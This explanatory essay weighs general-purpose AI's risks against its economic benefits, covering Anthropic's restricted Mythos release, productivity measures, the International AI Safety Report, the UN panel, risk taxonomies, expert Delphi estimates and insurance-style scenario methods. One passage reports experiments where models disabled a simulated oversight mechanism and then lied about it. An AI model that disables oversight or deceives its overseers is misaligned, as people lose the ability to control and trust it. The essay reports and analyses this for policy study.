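# Weighing the risks of general-purpose AI against its economic and innovation benefits

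## What is being compared, and who compares it

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task in many settings. A single system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can draft letters, write software, summarise research and operate a computer. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments, economists, companies and expert panels try to weigh the gains from these systems, such as faster work and research, against the harms, which range from fraud to, in the most extreme scenarios, human extinction. The comparison is hard partly because the same ability often produces both a gain and a harm.

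Finding security flaws in software is such an ability. These flaws are mistakes that let an outsider crash a program, steal data from it or take it over, and whoever finds one first can either repair it or use it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time), which the United Nations panel made a case study. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the whole OpenBSD search at under $20,000 for about a thousand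 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells the model, so figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, are a useful second source. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos found 271 of the April bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, and about a third of another 111, or nearly three quarters of the month's total. The rest came from outside reports, other AI models and older methods. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker usually has to chain several such bugs together to get through Firefox's layers of defence, so 423 fixes do not equal 423 prevented break-ins. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

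The danger and the benefit have the same origin. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, and that those improvements help with exploiting flaws as much as with patching them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. On the day of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. An open release at that point would have given attackers a way to find those flaws before software makers could fix them.

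Anthropic therefore restricted access to the model. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders would have a head start before other developers produced similar models. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. A week later it opened the model to the public with conditions, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company now offers two versions of one underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open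 to everyone, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work must apply for Mythos.

It is hard to judge whether the restriction was worth it, because nobody can count the attacks that would have followed an open release. The available numbers mostly cover the flaws found and the fixes shipped. Much of the debate about AI's risks and benefits is similarly lopsided, with figures for one side and almost none for the other.

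### The terms of the comparison

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a 2% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $1 million. Multiplying treats that chance as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, which is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of policies but much less obviously so for a harm that a society could suffer only once.

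A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or the severity of a harm. Keeping Mythos from the public made an attack less probable. A hospital that keeps good backups of its records will lose less in an attack, though the backups don't make one less probable.

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that causes it. If criminals used a freely available model to shut down a hospital, the patients would bear the loss, and the model's developer would bear little of it unless a court or a law made it pay. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but warned that it is hard to estimate. Externalities can also be good. Everyone who browses with Firefox is a little safer because of Mythos, and most of them have never paid Anthropic anything. A developer that considered only its own revenue and costs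 would ignore both the harm to the patients and the benefit to Firefox users, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Opportunity cost is the benefit given up by choosing one course over another. Restricting Mythos to a partner group from April to June had an opportunity cost, because software teams outside the group could not run it on their own code, and flaws they would have found remained there.

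On the benefit side the central term is productivity, which is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. It can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) strips that out. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually calculate its growth as what remains after subtracting the contributions of both:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

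Suppose output grows 4% in a year, hours do not change, the stock of machines and buildings grows 6%, and capital's share of income is one third. Output per hour rises 4%, but capital growth accounts for 2 points of that (a third of 6%), so total factor productivity rises only 2%. The distinction matters for AI because data centres are capital. If a country builds many of them, its output per worker may rise without the country becoming much better at turning inputs into output.

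None of these measures is in the same unit as deaths. To compare them, governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death by slightly reducing many people's risk of dying. In the United States it is about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to one person. If a hundred people each face that risk, one death is expected, and removing the risk for all of them is worth $10 million.

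The figure reflects what people will give up for small changes in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. It becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death will not necessarily pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. For one thing, few people have $5 million.

### Three different questions

Arguments about AI's risks and benefits often confuse three questions that have different answers: whether AI is worth having at all, how fast people should develop it, and whether a particular safeguard's benefits justify its drawbacks. Someone who opposes a testing requirement because AI may help cure diseases has argued that AI is worth having, but hasn't addressed whether the requirement is worthwhile.

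An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose general-purpose AI brings a country $1,000 billion in benefits and $100 billion in expected harm each year. Two safeguards are available, each costing $5 billion a year. Safeguard A would cut the expected harm by 10%, and safeguard B would cut it by 2%.

| $ billion a year | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
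| Expected harm | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Cost of safeguard | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Net benefit | 900 | 905 | 897 |

AI is overwhelmingly worth having in all three columns, but only safeguard A is worth buying. The $1,000 billion in the top row doesn't affect that result. If it were $200 billion or $10,000 billion, A would still gain $5 billion and B would still lose $3 billion. A safeguard is worth buying when the harm it removes is greater than its cost. The fact that AI could do enormous damage doesn't justify B either, because B removes too little of that damage to cover its cost.

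Some safeguards work by blocking use, so they cost more as AI becomes more useful, which supports concerns about overregulation. In this example, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of all valuable work costs $10 billion a year, and would cost $100 billion if the benefits were ten times as large. AI's total benefit therefore affects the cost of these safeguards, but it is not a reason to ignore the harm.

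The safeguards on the public version of Mythos are of this blocking kind. Anthropic explained in its June release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that questions on some sensitive topics go to a weaker model, and that the filter sometimes catches harmless requests but triggers on average in under 5% of sessions. False alarms presumably affect a smaller share, since some triggers will be real attempts at misuse, and users who trigger the filter still get the weaker model's answer. The safeguard therefore reduces the model's value by well under 5%, unless the affected sessions are unusually valuable, as a security team's might well be. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much expected damage from cyberattacks it prevents, which is much harder to estimate.

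Deciding how fast to develop AI takes another calculation. In the example, delaying everything by a year gives up $900 billion of net benefit, so the delay is worthwhile only if the safety work done in that year reduces later harm by more than that. A person can consistently think that AI is well worth having, that a year's delay would be a mistake, and that safeguard A should be compulsory. A person can also accept the benefits in full and still want the delay, if the later harm it would prevent is large enough.

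### The two main expert assessments

In the Mythos case, a company weighed the risks against the benefits, as is usual. The United Nations panel observed that developers define the levels of risk at which they restrict a model, without standard tests or outside verification. Governments that want to form their own view can draw on two international scientific assessments.

The older of the two is the *International AI Safety Report*. World leaders commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, chairs the report. He leads a writing team of over 30, and more than 100 experts contribute. Over 30 countries and international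 organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the text. The published list of nominating countries includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

The report is about risk, and since the second edition it has covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In a short passage on benefits, they argue that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption, so getting the benefits depends on managing the risks. If that is right, a safeguard can recover some of its cost through wider use, an effect the table above leaves out. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, four months before Mythos. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues could say only that it remained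 uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider brief. The General Assembly created it in 2025, through resolution 79/325, to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. It appointed 40 experts from all five UN regional groups for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from governments. Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report about three months later, on 1 July. The report covers seven domains, including science and health, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. It excludes military uses because the General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*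 web page, the next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it might appear, because they share a chair, at least two members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. Both, for instance, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. This is better read as one shared view than as two independent findings.

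Neither body generally recommends policies. The UN panel aims to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but it does not always keep to this. In discussing chatbots that flatter or mislead vulnerable users, it wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. People associated with the report spoke more freely. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the potential great and the risks real, and urged leaders to act without delay. Ressa warned that humanity would fail to realise AI's potential gains on the present course.

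Neither body subtracts the harms from the benefits. The UN panel promised a "balanced" analysis, by which it meant reading the evidence without leaning towards optimism or pessimism. It did not measure the benefits and harms in a common unit to work out which are larger.

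## How assessments classify the risks

Weighing AI's harms against its benefits first requires a list of the harms. The choice of list affects the result, because an omitted harm counts as zero and one listed under two headings may count twice.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) sorts eight risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in a way nobody intended. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society and the economy, and can arise even if nobody means any harm and every system works as designed.

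Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Criminal content includes cloned voices for fraud and fake sexual images. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The evidence on manipulation comes mostly from experiments. In one experiment with 1,242 participants, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI model, and by 9 points after they talked to another person. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of a cyberattack, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. The evidence on weapons concerns knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures,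 but a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures.

Malfunctions are either unreliability or loss of control. Unreliable systems invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The evidence for this risk comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 could not cause a real loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks.

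The systemic risks are to jobs and to human autonomy, which here means people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one online labour platform were earning 5.2% less a month. Three months after a group of clinicians began using AI to help detect tumours, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

Few of these findings measure harm directly. The survey of fake images does, because it counts victims, but the virology test measures what a model can do. To estimate the expected harm from that ability, somebody would have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how many would succeed only because of AI, and how many others would die. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in their list doesn't imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires a policy response.

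### What the narrower scope leaves out

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio gives two reasons for concentrating on emerging risks: they are highly uncertain, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and other bodies, including the UN panel, cover AI's broader effects. The governments at the Bletchley summit had already made a similar distinction in their declaration, which singled out safety risks from frontier AI, such as misuse and loss of control, while also recognising AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

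This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it makes the 2026 list a poor match for AI's total benefits. If an economist weighs the whole productivity gain from AI against the eight risks, the gain includes the output of models that learned from copyrighted books and run in power-hungry data centres, but the harms leave out any income writers lost and the emissions from power stations. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computing would use about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland, but they treat electricity as a possible limit on AI progress, not as a harm. Emissions are also easier to price than most of the risks that stayed on the list, since many governments already put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide.

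The narrower list works better for more specific questions, such as whether a new frontier model needs another safeguard. Most of the data centre's emissions will occur whether or not the developer adds a filter against weapons questions, so leaving emissions off the list has little effect on the answer.

The UN panel puts most of the missing harms back. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the panel's seven domains:

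- the state of AI science and where it is heading
- uses in research, health care, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, and effects on wider systems and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the information people rely on
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

Most of these are areas of life rather than kinds of harm, so gains and losses appear together. Under autonomy, for example, the United Nations panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does, and that chatbots have been blamed in court for deaths after failing to respond properly to suicidal users. This arrangement makes it easier to compare risks with benefits than a list of risks alone would, but it splits single problems across several domains. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake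 images, video or audio of real people, come up under security, democracy and child safety. The two reports largely leave out copyright, which the UN panel mentions only in passing, mainly as a legal question that needs more study.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues note that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The Act's definition depends on the size of the harm and the model it comes from, whereas theirs depends on how the harm arises.

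The same event can therefore be systemic under one definition and not the other. A terrorist using a frontier model to start a pandemic would be a systemic risk in the EU's sense, but Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use. If doctors slowly lost diagnostic skill through using dozens of AI products from different companies, Bengio and colleagues would call the risk systemic, but it would be hard to fit into the EU's definition because no single model would be responsible. Two officials who agree that systemic risks deserve more money may have different dangers in mind.

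*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with tying risks to a model. AI systems built for one task, such as scoring job applicants or screening tenants, raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability wherever people use them. A general-purpose model carries different risks in each use. It might put unsuitable material in a children's story, reveal a client's secrets in a legal document or add a security flaw to a program. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Such properties are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, so Wang and colleagues recommend that regulation target uses and their effects.

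The argument for organising assessments by use also applies to comparisons of risk and benefit. Such an assessment would put the time a lawyer saves by drafting with AI beside the chance of an invented citation, since both come from the same use. This approach would work less well for loss of control or help with weapons, because those dangers depend largely on what a model can do, and an assessor who waited for a harmful use to appear might be too late.

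### Risks that grow with capability

A published list of risks stays fixed while AI models keep improving. One way to deal with this is to treat capability as a risk of its own, as the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the repository's compilers drew on 74 existing frameworks with 1,725 documented risks, and found that most fitted into 24 subdomains. One subdomain is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design. Others are outcomes, such as inequality and unemployment, or environmental harm. The 24 also include competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems as a result, and the centralisation of power, which has no section of its own in the 2026 *International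 AI Safety Report*.

Bengio and colleagues instead discuss the relevant abilities under each risk. Skill at writing code adds to the risk of cyberattacks, and laboratory knowledge adds to the risk of biological weapons. The risk of manipulation depends on how persuasive a model is, which increases with scale. In an experiment with 17 models, people's beliefs shifted about 1.8 percentage points more for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

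Loss of control requires several abilities at once, including long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and recognising a test. It also requires a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. A model that runs cloud servers has more opportunity than one that answers customers' questions. A developer can therefore lower the risk by limiting a model's access and permissions, without making the model less capable.

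The risk from unreliability can grow even as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes per task, but people use them more and trust them with more important work. If the failure rate halves while use triples, the number of failures rises by half, even before counting the higher stakes.

Many of the risks arise from the same AI capabilities. Persuasive ability contributes to both manipulation and loss of control, and coding skill contributes to cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control. So if coding skill improves faster than expected, several risks grow together. Suppose, for example, that two harms each have a 10% chance of costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion each, or $20 billion in total, whether or not the harms are connected. But the chance that both happen is 1% if they are independent and 10% if the same advance in capability triggers both. The expected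 total doesn't show this difference in how likely the worst outcome is, which matters a great deal for harms that a society might not recover from.

How far AI capabilities will rise is uncertain. For the 2026 report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, supplied four scenarios for 2030 and judged all of them plausible.

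| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that handle structured reasoning and computer tasks, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
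| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own, though mostly still behind at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

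The relative importance of the eight risks differs between these futures. If progress stalled, fraud, fake images and unreliable advice could still grow as more people used existing tools, but loss of control would be a much smaller concern because it requires AI that can work alone for long periods. If progress accelerated, loss of control would become far more pressing. The labour-market risk would too, because the economists who expect large falls in wages and employment mostly assume that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks.

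One of the scenarios, a stall at the level of 2025, now looks very unlikely, because the United Nations panel found that progress had not slowed and might be speeding up. In a forecasting study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. The panel reported a top score of 88% by mid-2026, on a set that includes harder problems.

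Bengio and colleagues put the longest software task that AI could complete half the time at about 2.5 hours in 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 67 times as long, so reaching it would take just over six doublings. The UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. At that pace, AI would reach month-long tasks roughly between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. At least in software, the "Progress continues" scenario therefore requires only that the slower trend continue, not a breakthrough. However, a 50% success rate is a low standard for professional work, and tidy software tasks are easier than most jobs.

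Benefits also depend on the scenario, so a fair comparison must assess risks and benefits under the same one. For example, it is misleading to weigh the cures that superhuman AI might discover against only the harms of present-day chatbots, or today's modest productivity gains against a loss of control over far more capable systems.

### Overlaps and missing units

Bengio and colleagues say that their risk categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, a criminal might clone an executive's voice, persuade an employee to hand over a password and use it to break into the company's network. This single crime involves criminal content, manipulation and a cyberattack. Some of the overlap comes from the classification itself. They place manipulation under malicious use, but they include in it companion apps that make users emotionally dependent without anyone intending it,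 and they discuss the same apps again under human autonomy.

Repeating a danger across categories is harmless for readers who want to understand it, but adding up the categories counts the shared losses more than once. If criminal content causes $10 billion of losses a year, cyberattacks cause $15 billion, and $4 billion of those losses belong to both categories, the total is 10 + 15 − 4 = $21 billion, not $25 billion. The subtraction requires an estimate of the overlap, which separate studies of each risk rarely provide.

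The MIT repository's compilers assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain. This prevents them from counting an entry twice, but the same harm can still fall under several subdomains. Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains, acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If a developer had also rushed the system out to beat a rival, deaths from the weapon could count under competitive dynamics too. Adding up the experts' estimates for the 24 subdomains would therefore exaggerate the total.

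A safer method is to add up outcomes, such as deaths and financial losses, and to use the list of causes only to work out what a safeguard would change. Assessors can then credit a safeguard with reducing several overlapping risks. A measure that stops voice cloning, for example, may reduce fraud, manipulation and network break-ins, and an assessment that counts only one of these effects will undervalue it.

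Double counting can also happen between risks and benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that labour-market risks and productivity gains often come from the same uses of AI. Suppose a company pays translators $10 million a year, and AI can do the same work for $1 million. The company saves $9 million. The translators find other jobs that pay $6 million in total, so they are $4 million worse off. If the new jobs produce as much value as they pay, the country gains $5 million overall. That figure already includes the translators' loss, so an assessment that subtracts the loss again as a labour-market risk counts it twice.

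An analyst can list the company's $9 million benefit and the translators' $4 million loss separately, or list a net gain of $5 million. Subtracting the $4 million again from the net gain, as a labour-market risk, counts the loss twice and gives $1 million. Listing only the company's $9 million leaves the loss out. The right treatment depends on how the analyst measured the benefit. A forecast of national output should already allow for what displaced workers stop producing, while a company's estimate of its own savings does not. Neither figure includes the distress of losing a career, which is a separate harm, or shows that the translators lost while the company gained.

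Other harms have no agreed unit. To rate all 24 subdomains on one scale, Saeri and colleagues defined a "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms or privacy. At the US value of a statistical life, about $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They used the best scale they could find, but none of its ten areas of harm included AI systems as possible victims, so it did not cover one of their 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems.

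The concentration of power and the loss of trust are difficult to value for the same reason. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Those figures measure concentration, but not how much it harms anyone. The panel also describes a "liar's dividend", in which a dishonest politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

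Part of such a harm can sometimes be measured in money. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, although the role of a platform's algorithms remains in dispute. An accountant could work out the cost of rerunning an election, but not the harm done when voters stop believing the results. A comparison made only in dollars would treat that loss of trust as zero, so an analyst who cannot put a dollar figure on a harm should at least describe it next to the total.

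## How the size of the risks is estimated

Estimating the size of a risk usually takes four steps. An analyst describes how the harm could happen (a threat scenario), tests whether an AI model can do its part, estimates how often the whole scenario would succeed, and estimates the loss each time it did. The evidence is strongest on what the model can do and sparse on how often the scenario would succeed.

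In one hypothetical scenario, a criminal group uses a frontier model to break into a country's payment system and shut it down for weeks. Testers can measure part of this risk directly by giving the model software with known flaws and counting how many it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, runs such tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

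The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the model, because a group that scores highly with the model might have done as well without it. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, though models have improved greatly since then.

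Suppose that ten groups a year attempt the payment attack, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that a success costs $100 billion. Then:

added expected loss = attempts a year × added chance of success × loss per success

= 10 × 0.002 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year

Police records give some idea of how often gangs try to attack banks, though better AI tools may attract new attackers. Past outages give some idea of what a successful attack would cost. How much AI raises the chance of success is almost entirely a judgment, because no test reproduces a real bank's defences, a gang's patience and the efforts of the people trying to stop it.

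A second expert might think the model adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.2. Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, the expected loss would also be ten times smaller, falling from $2 billion to $200 million a year. A safeguard that halves the added risk for $500 million a year would save $1 billion a year by the first estimate and $100 million by the second, so only the first expert would buy it. If the experts also disagreed tenfold about both the number of attempts and the size of the loss, in the same direction, their estimates would differ by a factor of 1,000.

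### The Delphi study

When there are no past cases to count, analysts mostly get their probabilities by asking experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and put up a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79%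 were from Europe or North America.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming no new AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigations. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

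| Risk | No new mitigations (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new mitigations, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With new mitigations, the risks of environmental harm (12%) and of inequality and unemployment (11%) were still above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

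These numbers are startling, but the financial threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low. Any loss of more than $100 billion counted, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because estimates of the yearly damage from some AI risks were already above $10 billion.

The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how correlated the risks are, so the separate estimates don't establish that one is nearly certain. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks all depended on the same events, it could be little more than the chance of the most likely one, estimated at about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

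The difference between the two columns is more useful for decisions about safeguards than either column alone. The experts thought mitigations would remove nearly half the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities and more than half the risk from competitive dynamics. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts, so different experts may have pictured very different policies. The researchers also didn't ask what the policies would cost or which ones would work, so the result supports taking some action, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular rule is worth its cost.

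The intervals in the table describe the uncertainty in the average answer, so they make the experts look more united than they were. Individual answers differed sharply, especially on the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, which have no historical rates to start from, than about risks such as cybercrime. When all the experts picked their three biggest concerns from the full list, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity.

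The experts agreed more about who is most at risk. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. If they are right, much of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who create the risk.

### Estimates of extinction

None of the Delphi figures is a probability of extinction. A million deaths would be a catastrophe, but they would amount to about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

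The best-known figures on extinction come from a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. For catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people, they report tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The survey and the 3% figure both predate the models of 2026, such as Mythos.

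Critics have good reasons to distrust such numbers. One is that the answers can depend on how the question is worded. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 10% came from a question about humans failing to control advanced AI, and the 5% from a question about AI advances in general. The first outcome is part of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different groups answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change of wording apparently doubled the answer. A defender can reply that a factor of two is small compared with the differences among experts, and that both answers are far above zero.

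Selection is a more serious problem for the Delphi study. People who worry about AI are presumably more likely to study its risks, to volunteer for a survey about them and to finish it. Participants also rated only risks in their own specialty, which could raise the estimates further. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but they chose specialists because general forecasters don't know enough to distinguish between 24 technical risks. That is a fair defence of the study's ranking of the risks, but a weaker defence of its percentages.

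Finally, nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, often give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do. Their record supports the lower estimates, but success at forecasting elections and oil prices is only modest evidence of skill at judging a one-off event decades away. The specialists' forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and the FrontierMath forecast described earlier was far too cautious. This suggests that specialists don't always exaggerate, though faster progress than expected doesn't prove greater danger.

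Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. That description seems to fit the extinction figures too. They are good evidence that many informed people consider the risk too large to ignore, but they give little basis for choosing between 3% and 10%. But an analyst who refuses to use any number still has to decide what to do, and leaving the risk out treats it as zero. Economists who use such figures in growth models should therefore try a wide range.

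### Written scenarios with insurance estimates

An expert who gives a probability of catastrophe has to imagine a catastrophe first, and two experts may imagine different ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing the scenario down and giving it to insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living.

The idea of estimating losses from a detailed scenario is borrowed from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In one of its exercises, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The instructions gave the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but these details let insurers look up which of their customers were inside the contaminated area.

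Under the proposal, an agency writes a similarly detailed story about AI. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with AI's help and contaminates subway cars that carry 5,000 people. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates with data on past events, publishes the result and writes the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers to be independent of the underwriters, so that the same people don't both write a story and estimate its likelihood.

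The mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes of a given type occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For events with a history, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, so two events in 40 years give λ = 0.05. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both λ and ξ. In the payment example, ten attempts a year with an added success rate of 0.2% give λ = 0.02. With an average loss of $100 billion, the expected loss is again $2 billion a year.

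An average doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. If there is a 2% chance each year of a $100 billion loss, the average loss is $2 billion a year, but the loss would be zero in a typical year and $100 billion about once in 50 years. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly loss varies, is about $14 billion, seven times the average.

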